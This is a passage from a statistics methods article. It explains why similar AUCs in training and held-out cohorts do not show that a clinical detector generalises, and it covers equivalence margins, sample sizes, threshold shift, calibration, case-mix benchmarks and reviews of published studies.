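With 100 positive and 100 negative patients in each cohort and an AUC of 0.85 in both, the standard error is 0.0275 for each AUC and 0.039 for their difference. The 90% interval then extends 0.064 on either side of the observed difference, so developers with an equivalence margin of 0.05 could not show equivalence even if the two observed AUCs were identical. With identical AUCs, they would need about 164 positive and 164 negative patients per cohort for the interval to fit within the margin. The observed difference is rarely exactly zero, so they would need many more for a good chance of showing equivalence.

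The next table gives the number of positive patients needed in each cohort, along with an equal number of negative patients, for an 80% chance of success when the true AUC is 0.85 in both populations.

| Margin | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 130 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 516 | 373 |
| 0.03 | 1,432 | 1,034 |
| 0.02 | 3,221 | 2,326 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. Adding patients only to the held-out cohort narrows the interval by a limited amount, because the training AUC is uncertain too. With 100 positive and 100 negative patients in the training cohort, the 90% interval for the AUC difference would be ±0.045 even with an unlimited number of held-out patients.

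Per-patient AUCs need a different calculation, because the unit is the patient and the measure is the probability of superiority. Stefan Wellek's textbook *Testing Statistical Hypotheses of Equivalence and Noninferiority* (2010) describes an equivalence test based on the Mann-Whitney statistic. Its null hypothesis is that the probability of superiority lies outside a band around 0.5, such as 0.4 to 0.6. The test rejects this if the estimate is close enough to 0.5, measured in standard errors. In large cohorts, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the probability of superiority lies inside the band.

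If per-patient AUCs have the same distribution in both cohorts, a study needs about 143 patients per cohort for an 80% chance of showing that the probability that a patient from one cohort has a higher AUC than a patient from the other lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The margin of 0.1 has to be about 2.93 standard errors wide, which requires a standard error of about 0.034. Only babies with seizures have a per-patient AUC, and they made up half of the Helsinki training cohort, so getting 143 of them would mean recruiting about 290 similar babies.

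Helsinki had groups of 39 and 24. Even an estimate of 0.5 would have had a 90% interval from 0.38 to 0.62, which is wider than the band. Wellek's cut-off is slightly more lenient than the interval check in small cohorts, but it would still have required an estimate between about 0.49 and 0.51. The estimate from the published quartiles was 0.62. The study therefore had almost no chance of showing equivalence at this margin, however good the detector was.

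The band from 0.4 to 0.6 is also loose, because a detector that passes could still be useless for nearly 20% of new patients, by the earlier arithmetic for complete failures.

Developers can work out these sample sizes before they collect data. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) provide free software in *Ready to ROC?* that simulates AUC studies to find the sample size for an equivalence test, and they stress choosing the smallest difference that matters before running it.

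Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training a neural network and found AUCs within 0.006 of each other. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33, because they had trained only two networks by each method. They calculated afterwards that this design had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80% chance would have needed 12 networks per method even if the methods were exactly equal.

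They trained the networks repeatedly but tested them all on the same data, and they point out that extra training runs cannot reveal a difference specific to that test set. Likewise, repeating a clinical detector's training makes the result more certain for the held-out patients but gives no information about other patients.

### Non-inferiority declared without a margin

Tapani and colleagues used an ordinary test of no difference, with no margin, when they changed their verdict on the detector's agreement with the experts from inferior to non-inferior. They calculated how far the kappa between detector and expert fell short of the kappa between the two experts. If the 95% interval for this shortfall included zero, they assumed that the detector was equivalent or non-inferior.

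| Detector and test babies | Shortfall in kappa | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 28 babies | 0.085 | 0.011 to 0.176 | inferior |
| Original, last 18 babies | 0.084 | 0.003 to 0.226 | inferior |
| Retrained, last 18 babies | 0.077 | −0.002 to 0.232 | non-inferior |

The verdict changed because the lower end of the interval fell below zero, from 0.003 to −0.002. A non-inferiority test depends on the upper end, which shows how large the shortfall might be, and retraining raised that end slightly, from 0.226 to 0.232. Both detectors therefore fail with a margin below 0.226 and pass with a margin above 0.232. With a margin between those values, the original detector passes and the retrained one fails, the reverse of the published verdict.

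The first two rows show the effect of testing on fewer babies. The detector and its estimated shortfall are practically the same in both, but with ten fewer babies the lower end of the interval dropped from 0.011 to 0.003. If the test had included another one or two fewer babies, the original detector would probably have counted as non-inferior without any retraining.

The 28-baby figure comes from the comparison with the second expert, and the 18-baby figures appear to as well. Against the first expert, the shortfall in kappa on all 28 babies was 0.197, with an interval from 0.149 to 0.269. Retraining helped the detector, raising its AUC and sensitivity on the same 18 babies. But the kappa data support only the conclusion that, after retraining, the detector agreed with an expert somewhat less well than the experts agreed with each other, and the shortfall could be anywhere from nothing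 to about 0.23. A shortfall of 0.23 would be large, since the experts' own kappa was 0.79 on the full cohort.

### Choosing a margin

Choosing the margin is the hardest part of an equivalence test, because statistics cannot determine it. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, explain that too wide a margin makes a claim of equivalence meaningless, while too narrow a margin leaves the study little chance of showing equivalence. They cite a review of published drug trials that found many margins so wide that the claims were "clearly unconvincing".

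A detector's margin should come from the decision it is meant to inform. One sensible limit is the performance of whatever the hospital would use otherwise. On the Helsinki held-out babies, the new detector had a pooled AUC of 0.967, against 0.949 for the comparison detector with the older features. A margin of 0.05 would accept a loss nearly three times as large as that 0.018 advantage.

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, fixed a margin on the AUC in advance. Using records of 50,356 heart transplant recipients, they converted five models that predict death within a year into nomograms, charts on which a doctor adds up points for each risk factor. They wanted to show that each nomogram kept at least 90% of its model's discrimination (ability to rank patients) above chance. An AUC of 0.646 is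 0.146 above chance, so the nomogram had to keep at least 0.131 and could lose about 0.015, which is the margin.

The test included 9,255 patients who had their transplants in 2020–2022, later than all the training patients. Of these, 859 died within a year. To pass, a nomogram needed the lower end of its 95% interval to meet the criterion, and all five full-length nomograms passed. Two of five much shorter versions, refitted to the outcome, also passed. One failed because its estimate fell short of the criterion. The other two had estimates that met the criterion, but their intervals were too wide to confirm it. A researcher using the ordinary rule might have counted those two as successes.

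Pigot and colleagues could use such a small margin partly because they compared two models on the same patients, as the Helsinki developers did with two versions of their detector. In the earlier example with 100 positive and 100 negative patients, the interval of ±0.064 would shrink to about ±0.029 if the errors of the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.8. Training and held-out cohorts contain different patients, so the interval for the difference between their AUCs does not shrink in this way.

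The study shows that the charts perform about as well as the models on recent patients, but it does not test whether either kept the AUC it had on earlier ones. Pigot and colleagues note that their criterion measures faithfulness to the original model, not clinical adequacy, which matters because the original AUCs were only 0.62 to 0.65. They set no margin when they compared the charts with three other kinds of model, and they state that those comparisons "can detect a difference but cannot establish equivalence".

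Requiring a model to keep 90% of its discrimination above chance is strict for a weak model and lenient for a strong detector. At a pooled AUC of 0.955, it would allow a drop to 0.910, which doubles the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.5% to 9%. When the AUC is close to 1, a limit on the share of wrongly ordered pairs makes more sense. If developers would accept a 50% increase in that share, from 4.5% to 6.75%, the margin would be an AUC loss of 0.0225. The Helsinki pooled result would meet that margin, because its interval extends only to a loss of 0.015.

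*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a margin of 0.005, fixed before any computation, and gives three reasons for it. The margin was smaller than any plausibly meaningful difference, about a tenth of the effect that prompted the study, and about as large as the variation between training runs. Only the first reason bears on whether a loss is acceptable. Variation between runs, for example, determines only how hard the margin is to meet. A margin this narrow is feasible in a paired comparison on a large data set, but with different patients in each cohort and an AUC of 0.85, it would take more than 50,000 positive patients per cohort.

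### Margins set after seeing the data

Statisticians disagree about whether researchers who set no equivalence margin in advance, like Tapani and colleagues, may choose one afterwards. Campbell and Gustafson describe an extreme case in which researchers see the confidence interval first and then choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. These researchers would claim equivalence every time, so the test would no longer limit false claims of equivalence to 5%.

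Campbell and Gustafson argue, however, that a margin must be independent of the data, whether or not it was set in advance. The makers of an inhaled insulin set no margin for one trial, but the FDA later accepted non-inferiority because the interval reached only 0.3 percentage points, within the agency's standard margin of 0.4 for insulins. The makers of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin they had fixed in advance, but the FDA's advisers judged it too generous. The agency refused approval, partly over concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that someone without a stake in the result set the margin. Detectors have no agreed standard margin for reviewers to apply.

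Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose replacing the fixed margin with the smallest margin that the data support. This margin comes with a guarantee that the true effect is below it with, for example, 95% probability over repeated studies. A hospital could then decide whether a loss of that size is tolerable. For the Helsinki pooled AUCs, the margin would be about 0.010, the one-sided 95% limit on the loss.

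Critics object that this is not a test, because data always meet a margin derived from them. One critic, Ng, calculated that an identical repeat of the study would confirm the finding only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the number should be judged by its usefulness to decision-makers. They accept one restriction, that researchers must fix the confidence level in advance. Trying several levels and picking the most favourable margin would break the guarantee, unless researchers use the e-value, a newer measure of evidence that allows such choices.

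For detectors, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Campbell and Gustafson also advise researchers without a margin to report the confidence interval, and the lower end of that interval gives nearly the same information as Koobs and Koning's margin. A fixed margin is still needed when someone, such as a regulator or a hospital buying the detector, has to make a yes-or-no decision, and that person has the best claim to set it.

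### What regulators ask for

EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft whose public consultation closed on 31 May 2026. It covers drug trials, not detectors, but it is the most detailed official guidance on arguing from similarity. EMA asks for a stricter check than the usual TOST, with the 95% interval rather than the 90% interval inside the margin, so the chance of a false claim is 2.5%. With an AUC of 0.85 and a margin of 0.05, a non-inferiority comparison at the 2.5% level needs about 473 positive and 473 negative patients per cohort, instead of 373 of each at the 5% level. Passing the test does not guarantee approval, since EMA weighs all the evidence on benefits and risks.

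EMA also warns that a badly run trial tends to make two treatments look more alike than they are, which hurts a sponsor trying to show that a drug is better but helps one trying to show similarity. Careless labelling likewise brings AUCs closer together. If 10% of the cases labelled positive are really negative and 10% of those labelled negative are really positive, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a true AUC of 0.85 would measure as 0.78 and a true 0.75 as 0.70, so a loss of 0.10 would look like 0.08. Developers who claim that two AUCs are equivalent should therefore show that their reference labels were good enough to reveal a difference.

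The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices has an appendix on performance validation. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency expects objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably for its intended use, and mentions the AUC among the relevant measures. A non-significant AUC difference between two small cohorts would be weak evidence of reliable performance.

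### When there are too few patients

Developers of detectors for rare conditions can fairly object that they will never have 500 positive patients, or even 143. The Helsinki group had long recordings from 28 newborns, made over about six years. Many useful detectors would go unpublished if they had to pass an equivalence test first.

Developers with few patients can claim less, but they can still publish an estimate with its interval. In the earlier example of 40 held-out patients with an AUC of 0.93, they can state with 95% confidence that the AUC on patients like these is above about 0.82 (calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limit below 1). If the best alternative has an AUC of 0.75, that is a worthwhile result, and it needs no comparison with the training cohort. They can also run a rival detector on the same patients and make a paired comparison.

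Small studies can also be combined if they report their results in usable form. Most of the 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs were too small to be conclusive alone, but together they showed that the drugs save lives. To combine five studies of a seizure detector, a researcher needs an AUC and a confidence interval from each, and reporting only "p > 0.05" leaves out both. With Koobs and Koning's method, researchers can multiply the e-values from independent studies to get a tighter limit on the loss.

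A Bayesian analysis is another option for small cohorts. It combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible loss was beforehand, to give the probability that the loss is within the margin. With a flat prior, which favours no value, the Helsinki pooled AUCs give a probability of about 99% that the loss is below 0.02 and about 81% that there was no loss. Hoenig and Heisey remark that a Bayesian would find the quarrel over non-significant results foolish. But a Bayesian still has to choose a margin to reach a verdict, and with two dozen patients the answer can depend heavily on the prior. Results from other hospitals, such as the fall in AUC that the Cork group saw with an earlier version of the Helsinki detector, would justify a more pessimistic prior.

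## How a detector can change while its AUC stays the same

A detector can perform differently on new patients even when a large enough study shows that its AUC is practically the same in the training and held-out cohorts. If the scores change but keep their order, the AUC stays the same, even if the detector now misses many more cases. The AUC also depends on how varied the patients are, so a detector that has become worse can keep its AUC in a cohort where cases are easier to tell from non-cases.

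### When all the scores shift

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for negative cases and 1.5 for positive cases, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The detector raises an alarm when a score is above 1.0. At a new hospital, every score is 0.5 lower, perhaps because the equipment there records a weaker signal.

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
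| Mean score, negative cases | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean score, positive cases | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 patients, 100 of them positive | 31 | 50 |
| False alarms in the same 1,000 patients | 143 | 60 |

The AUC is the same because the two curves are still 1.5 apart. With enough patients, this detector would pass an equivalence test of the AUCs at any margin. It misses half of the cases, but the staff might trust it more than their colleagues at the original hospital do, because nearly half of its alarms are now correct instead of a third.

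The changes that Tapani and colleagues found in Helsinki went in the same direction, with lower sensitivity and almost unchanged specificity.

Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, note that any such change leaves the whole ROC curve identical. They propose measuring the drift by applying the same thresholds to both cohorts and recording how much sensitivity and specificity change at each one. At the threshold of 1.0 in the example, sensitivity changes by 0.19 and specificity by 0.09, a combined distance of 0.21. Their drift score, which averages the squared distance over all thresholds, is a useful warning sign. But the average includes thresholds that no hospital would choose, so a buyer should look first at the drift at the operating threshold.

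They also point out that the ROC curve doesn't show how sensitive a detector is to small changes in its threshold. If the detector in the example gave scores ten times smaller and used a threshold of 0.1, its AUC would not change, but a shift of only 0.05 would harm its performance as much as the shift of 0.5 did before.

Developers can hide a shift by choosing a new threshold on the held-out cohort. Moving the threshold to 0.5 in the example would restore the original sensitivity and specificity exactly. But a hospital that installs the detector with the old threshold will not get those results. To reset the threshold itself, it would need labelled patients of its own, preferably many. With 20 positive patients, the resulting sensitivity could easily miss its target by 20 percentage points.

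### A threshold that failed on new data

The mismatch can be severe, as a study of oral cancer shows. In *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets*, Naveed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell cancerous from normal tissue by its levels of 30 microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. On 340 cancer samples and 59 normal ones from four public datasets, the cross-validation AUC was 0.96 and sensitivity was 92%. They then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other three, and classified a left-out sample as cancer if its predicted probability exceeded 0.5. The counts below follow from their published rates.

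| Dataset left out | AUC | Cancers detected | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA (The Cancer Genome Atlas) | 0.81 | 43 of 285 | 0 of 30 |
| GSE28100 | 0.88 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 3 |
| GSE98463 | 0.86 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GSE168227 | 0.54 | 21 of 30 | 14 of 18 |

On the TCGA samples, the classifier ranked the cancer above the normal sample in about four out of five pairs, yet it detected only 15% of the cancers. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two groups would have correctly classified about 74% of the cancers and the same share of the normal samples. Naveed and colleagues conclude that the ranking partly carried over to the new dataset but the threshold did not.

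The AUC also fell well below its cross-validated value, so this is not a pure case of threshold shift. Leaving out TCGA, which supplied 84% of the cancers, left only 84 samples for training, and that alone could make a classifier poor. GSE28100 and GSE98463 are tiny, but they had nearly equal AUCs and opposite errors, with missed cancers in one and false alarms in the other. Naveed and colleagues normalised each dataset separately and did not correct for differences between datasets, which may be why one threshold did not suit them all.

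### Wrong probabilities in the right order

Some detectors show a probability instead of an alarm, and doctors act on it. If such a detector doubles every patient's predicted odds, its AUC does not change but its probabilities are wrong.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy (*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*). Its AUC was 0.708 in the 580 patients used to build it and 0.718 in 100 patients from another centre. The model overestimated risk at the new centre, even though people would usually take the similar AUCs as evidence that it generalises. Its calibration-in-the-large, the amount one must add to the predicted log-odds to match the observed frequency, was −1.043 there, where the ideal is 0. The true odds were therefore about a third of the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted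 risk of 50% had a real risk of about 26%. Doctors who relied on the prediction might limit the radiation dose to a tumour unnecessarily.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, did not reveal the problem either. It was 0.215 in the original patients and 0.207 in the new ones. Because 25 of the 100 new patients had the complication, giving each of them a risk of 25% would have produced a better (lower) score of 0.1875. The matching AUCs are also weak evidence, because the first comes from the training patients and the interval for the second runs from 0.576 to 0.831.

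*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* found the same pattern when it tested six existing models on a much larger cohort, 17,852 participants of the HUNT health study. The AUCs ranged from 0.768 to 0.789, but all six models overestimated the risk. Using the predictions of one of them, the Framingham model, at higher thresholds would have done more harm than good. A simple recalibration fixed this, and the model still ranked patients as well as before.

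Calibration often fails because the condition is more or less common at the new site. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) demonstrated this on 30 medical image classification tasks. It recommends estimating how common the condition is at the new site, then recalibrating the scores and resetting the decision rule. A detector can have the same AUC at two sites, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at both, but 89% of its alarms are correct if half of the patients have the condition and 30% are correct if one in twenty does.

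### How the mix of patients changes the AUC

The AUC is higher when patients differ more from each other. A model can easily rank a group that contains both very sick and very healthy people, but the same model will rank patients less accurately if they are all moderately ill.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose that the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves with the same standard deviation (SD). The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score also follows a bell curve, with an SD √2 times as large. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero. In a logistic regression, the distance between the two means equals the slope times the SD squared, so

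AUC = Φ(slope × SD / √2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The slope is how much a patient's true log-odds rise when the score rises by 1. If the score is a predicted log-odds, a correct model has a slope of 1. For a rare outcome, the SD in the formula is nearly the SD of all patients' scores.

| | Training cohort | Less varied cohort | More varied cohort |
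|---|---|---|---|
| SD of scores | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.14 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| AUC if the model were correct | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The model's AUC falls by 0.10 in the less varied cohort, although the model is exactly as valid there as before. In the more varied cohort, its AUC stays the same even though it has lost 30% of its predictive strength, and its predictions are now too extreme. For example, if the model correctly predicts a 1% risk for a typical patient, it predicts about 8% for a patient one SD above average, whose true risk is about 4%.

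Austin and Steyerberg checked the formula in 1,600 simulated scenarios where scores followed a bell curve in the whole population instead of in each group. It was very accurate up to an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. They also tried it on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario. For a model with many predictors of death, the formula gave an AUC of 0.855, and the actual AUC was 0.853. For a model with age alone, it gave 0.790, and the actual AUC was 0.759, so the formula is less reliable when the scores are far from bell-shaped.

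### The AUC a correct model would have

A comparison of two AUCs mixes the effect of the patients with the effect of the model. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate them. The most useful benchmark is the AUC that the model would have in the held-out cohort if all its predictions were right:

1. Use the model to predict the risk of every held-out patient.
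2. Simulate an outcome for each patient from that risk, so that a patient with a risk of 15% has the event in about 15 of 100 simulations.
3. Calculate the AUC against the simulated outcomes, and average it over at least 100 simulations.

If the actual AUC is well below this benchmark, the model's predictions are wrong for the new patients. If the benchmark is lower than the training AUC, the new patients are harder to tell apart. Refitting the model to the held-out cohort gives another benchmark, which shows how well the same predictions could do there.

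Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) used these benchmarks in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* to check a test that other researchers had proposed a year earlier. The test compares the AUCs in the two cohorts with those obtained after shuffling patients between them, and a non-significant result is taken to mean that the model is safe to transfer. Detector developers use a similar rule. Nieboer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of three situations, and the results for cohorts of 200 patients were as follows.

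| | Same patients, same predictor effect | More varied patients, weaker effect | Less varied patients, same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, development cohort | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC, held-out cohort | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Benchmark AUC | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Simulations in which the test was significant | 6% | 2% | 39% |

The test almost always passed the model whose predictor had lost a third of its effect, and it often rejected a model that was still correct. With 40 patients, it was significant for the weakened model in 3% of simulations and for the correct one in 18%. Larger cohorts only made it reject the correct model more often. The benchmark indicated the right cause in both situations.

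This also happened with real patients. Nieboer and colleagues built a model to predict death within six months of a serious head injury and tested it on 14 other cohorts. Its AUC was 0.71 in the original cohort and 0.72 in the HIT I cohort, and the test gave a p-value of 0.90. But the HIT I patients were more varied (their scores had an SD of 1.12, against 0.80 in the original cohort), and a correct model would have reached an AUC of 0.77. In the SLIN cohort, the AUC was 0.68 and the test rejected the model. The SLIN patients were less varied, and a correct model would have reached only 0.69, so the model was working about as well as it could.

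The test detected no problem in ten of the 14 cohorts, but the benchmarks agreed with that result in only two of the ten. In three of the remaining eight, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.07 below the benchmark. In the other five it was above the benchmark, because the predictors were more informative there than in the original cohort.

van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, replaced the simulation with a formula, the model-based concordance, and added a version that first recalibrates the predictions to the new cohort. The first figure reflects only the mix of patients, while the recalibrated one also reflects how far the model's effects have weakened or strengthened.

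van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, applied both to another head injury model, built on 1,716 patients in 19 European hospitals. Its expected AUC was 0.85 in those patients and 0.83 in 3,135 patients at 36 hospitals outside Europe. After recalibration it was 0.78. So about 0.02 of the drop came from the mix of patients and about 0.05 from the model itself. They also used the method to estimate an AUC for each hospital, which is useful because ordinary AUCs from small hospitals are erratic. The method steadies the estimates by pulling them towards the average, and this flatters the worst sites. In their simulation, the hospital with the lowest true AUC, 0.664, got an average estimate of about 0.715.

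These benchmarks all need a predicted risk for each patient. A support vector machine gives a raw score, so its developers would first have to convert scores into probabilities, using the training patients' cross-validated scores.

### Sorting new patients by how familiar they are

Benchmarks give one figure for a whole cohort. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts the new patients by how closely they resemble the training patients. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each patient's data and then reconstruct them. The autoencoder reconstructs unusual patients' data less accurately, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. A hospital that has the trained autoencoder can test a model this way without the training patients' data.

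One study tested a model for predicting death within 30 days of a heart valve implantation, using 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. It left out one hospital at a time and measured the Brier score. In four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than in internal validation. Reweighting the new patients to resemble the training patients shrank or eliminated the gap in three of those four. In the fourth, the gap largely remained, which suggests that something was wrong with the model itself.

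In every hospital, the model's error was much larger for unusual patients. Part of this may be because error was measured with the Brier score, which rises with the death rate even when the predicted risks are correct. A model that gives every patient the correct average risk gets a Brier score of 0.032 in a group where 3.3% die and 0.062 in a group where 6.6% die. If the unusual patients were also sicker, the model would look worse on them without being less accurate in any way that matters.

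How to handle unusual patients depends on where the model will be used. If it stays in the original hospitals, where such patients are rare, Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest flagging them and withholding the prediction. If it moves to the new hospital, they are part of the population it will be used on. The Helsinki safeguard does not flag unfamiliar signals, so staff could mistake an unfamiliar recording for a quiet one.

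A single AUC can also hide differences in performance between groups of patients within a cohort. In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate AUC around each patient, giving more weight to similar patients. They applied this method to PREVENT, a US model of heart disease risk, using data from a national health survey. The AUC was 0.88 in the half of participants where they expected the model to work best, and clearly lower in the other half. They caution that a low local AUC may mean only that people in that group have similar risks, which is the same case-mix effect on a smaller scale.

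### Why a similar cohort is a weaker test

A detector is unlikely to fail on a held-out cohort that closely resembles its training cohort. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes reproducibility (working on new patients from the same population) from transportability (working on a different but related population). A similar held-out cohort tests only reproducibility, which cross-validation has already estimated.

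To measure how similar two cohorts are, Debray and colleagues fit a membership model, which predicts a patient's cohort from their characteristics and outcome. An AUC of 0.5 for the membership model means that it cannot distinguish the cohorts, and a random split of one cohort gives an AUC of about 0.5. They tested a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, on three further cohorts.

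| | Training | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | primary care | primary care | primary care | secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the diagnostic model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

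Cohort 1 was almost indistinguishable from the training patients, so Debray and colleagues conclude that it tested only reproducibility. Even so, its predicted risks were too high. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had a real risk of about 13%. Cohorts that look alike on every recorded characteristic can still differ on unrecorded ones.

Cohorts 2 and 3 were harder tests because their patients differed from the training patients, so the good AUCs there are better evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. Their patients were also more varied, which Debray and colleagues expected to raise the AUC. Cohort 3 had the highest AUC, but the predicted risks there were too low, with a predicted 10% corresponding to an actual risk of about 17%. Doctors use such models to decide who can safely skip further tests, so underestimating risk is the dangerous error. Debray and colleagues still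 consider the model transportable after a simple recalibration.

### What to report beside the AUC

Developers should fix the operating threshold before they look at the held-out data, then report sensitivity and false alarms at that threshold in both cohorts, with uncertainty intervals. For a monitor that runs continuously, false alarms per hour are easier for staff to interpret than specificity. If developers also give results for a threshold they chose afterwards, they should say so and state how many labelled patients they used to choose it.

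A detector that gives probabilities also needs a calibration plot, the calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope. Debray and colleagues recommend the plot because those two numbers can look fine while the predictions are wrong in one range of risk. For a detector that gives only raw scores, developers can report the mean and SD of the scores for positive and negative cases in each cohort. In the example at the start of this section, that would have shown the shift of 0.5.

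Readers also need to know how the cohorts differ in equipment, illnesses, prevalence of the condition, and patient selection. Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and SD of the predicted log-odds in the training cohort, so that researchers without access to the original data can judge whether their own patients are more or less varied. Developers can also report the benchmark AUC for the held-out cohort, which they can calculate from the detector's existing predicted risks without recruiting new patients.

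## What reviews of published studies found

### How often authors read non-significance as sameness

Developers who conclude from a non-significant AUC difference that their detector generalises are treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none, which is a common mistake. No one appears to have counted how often they do this, but researchers have counted the same mistake in neighbouring fields.

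May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, looked for this mistake in the 194 scientific abstracts from a 2016 paediatric radiology meeting. Of these, 112 compared methods, and 36 of the 112 (32%) found no significant difference and claimed that the methods were equivalent or similar. None of the 36 was designed to test equivalence or non-inferiority, none stated its statistical power, and only one acknowledged that a small sample might have hidden a difference. The 112 presumably include some studies that found a significant difference, so the rate of this mistake among the rest must be higher than 32%.

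Many studies compare diagnostic tests without statistically testing the difference. Chen, Vali and colleagues, in *How do authors of comparative accuracy studies analyse data*, drew 200 studies at random from those included in systematic reviews published in 2023. In 166 of them the authors drew a conclusion about how the tests compared, but only 99 ran a formal test of the difference. Fifteen reported a sample size calculation, nine of them for the comparison. The review did not count how many authors claimed that two tests were the same.

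The largest recent count of how articles interpret non-significant results comes from psychology. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025), Murphy, Merz and colleagues read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant result, from ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that an effect exists but went undetected. They found no significant change over the years, but this does not show that the rate stayed the same.

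The reviewers' method produces high figures because they counted soft wording such as "the groups were similar", and when an article contained several statements they chose the most revealing one, which was often mistaken. Earlier counts in psychology, using different rules, gave 38%, 63% and 72%. Still, none of the 599 articles named a smallest effect of interest, which an equivalence test needs as its margin.

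Authors who want to show a difference also neglect uncertainty. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the image classification papers supported this with a significance test. The typical lead was 0.01 in accuracy, on a test set of about 500 images. For 58% of the classification papers, the estimated probability that the claim was false exceeded 30%. A developer can thus present a lead of 0.01 over a rival method as progress but dismiss a gap of 0.03 between training and held-out patients, even though a confidence interval would often show that the data support neither conclusion.

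### Five recent papers, each from one hospital

Five papers published between October 2025 and November 2026 show how developers apply this reasoning to AUCs, though they can't show how common the practice is. Each team randomly split one hospital's patients into a training cohort and a held-out cohort, so the two cohorts were alike and no model was tested on patients from another hospital. Two teams obtained the training AUC by cross-validation. The other three apparently measured it on the same patients they had used to fit the model.

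Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a clinical prediction model for Aspergillus fumigatus sensitization*, built a model that uses sex and a blood antibody level to detect asthma patients who are sensitised to a common mould. Its AUC was 0.96 in 68 training patients and 0.88 in 24 held-out patients. They interpret the p-value of 0.326 for the difference as "indicating preserved discriminative performance". But the share of pairs of sensitised and non-sensitised patients that the model ranked wrongly tripled, from 4% to 12%. The two published intervals (0.92 to 0.99 and 0.74 to 1.00) imply a 95% interval for the loss in AUC of about −0.06 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss that would make the model mediocre.

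The best cut-off for the predicted probability changed even more, from 0.29 in the training cohort to 0.78 in the held-out cohort, so a patient with a predicted probability of 0.50 would count as sensitised by the first and not by the second. Liu and colleagues chose the second cut-off using the same 24 held-out patients on whom they measured its sensitivity (75%) and specificity (100%). The interval for that cut-off runs from 0.03 to 0.80, so the cohort was too small to locate a cut-off. Liu and colleagues call the model exploratory and ask for tests at several centres.

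Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Establishment and Validation of a Model of Indwelling Nasogastric Tube*. Their random forest predicts which stroke patients will need a feeding tube a week after admission. Its AUC was 0.850 in five-fold cross-validation on 442 patients and 0.853 in 111 held-out patients. They call this gap of 0.003 "the primary indicator of model generalizability".

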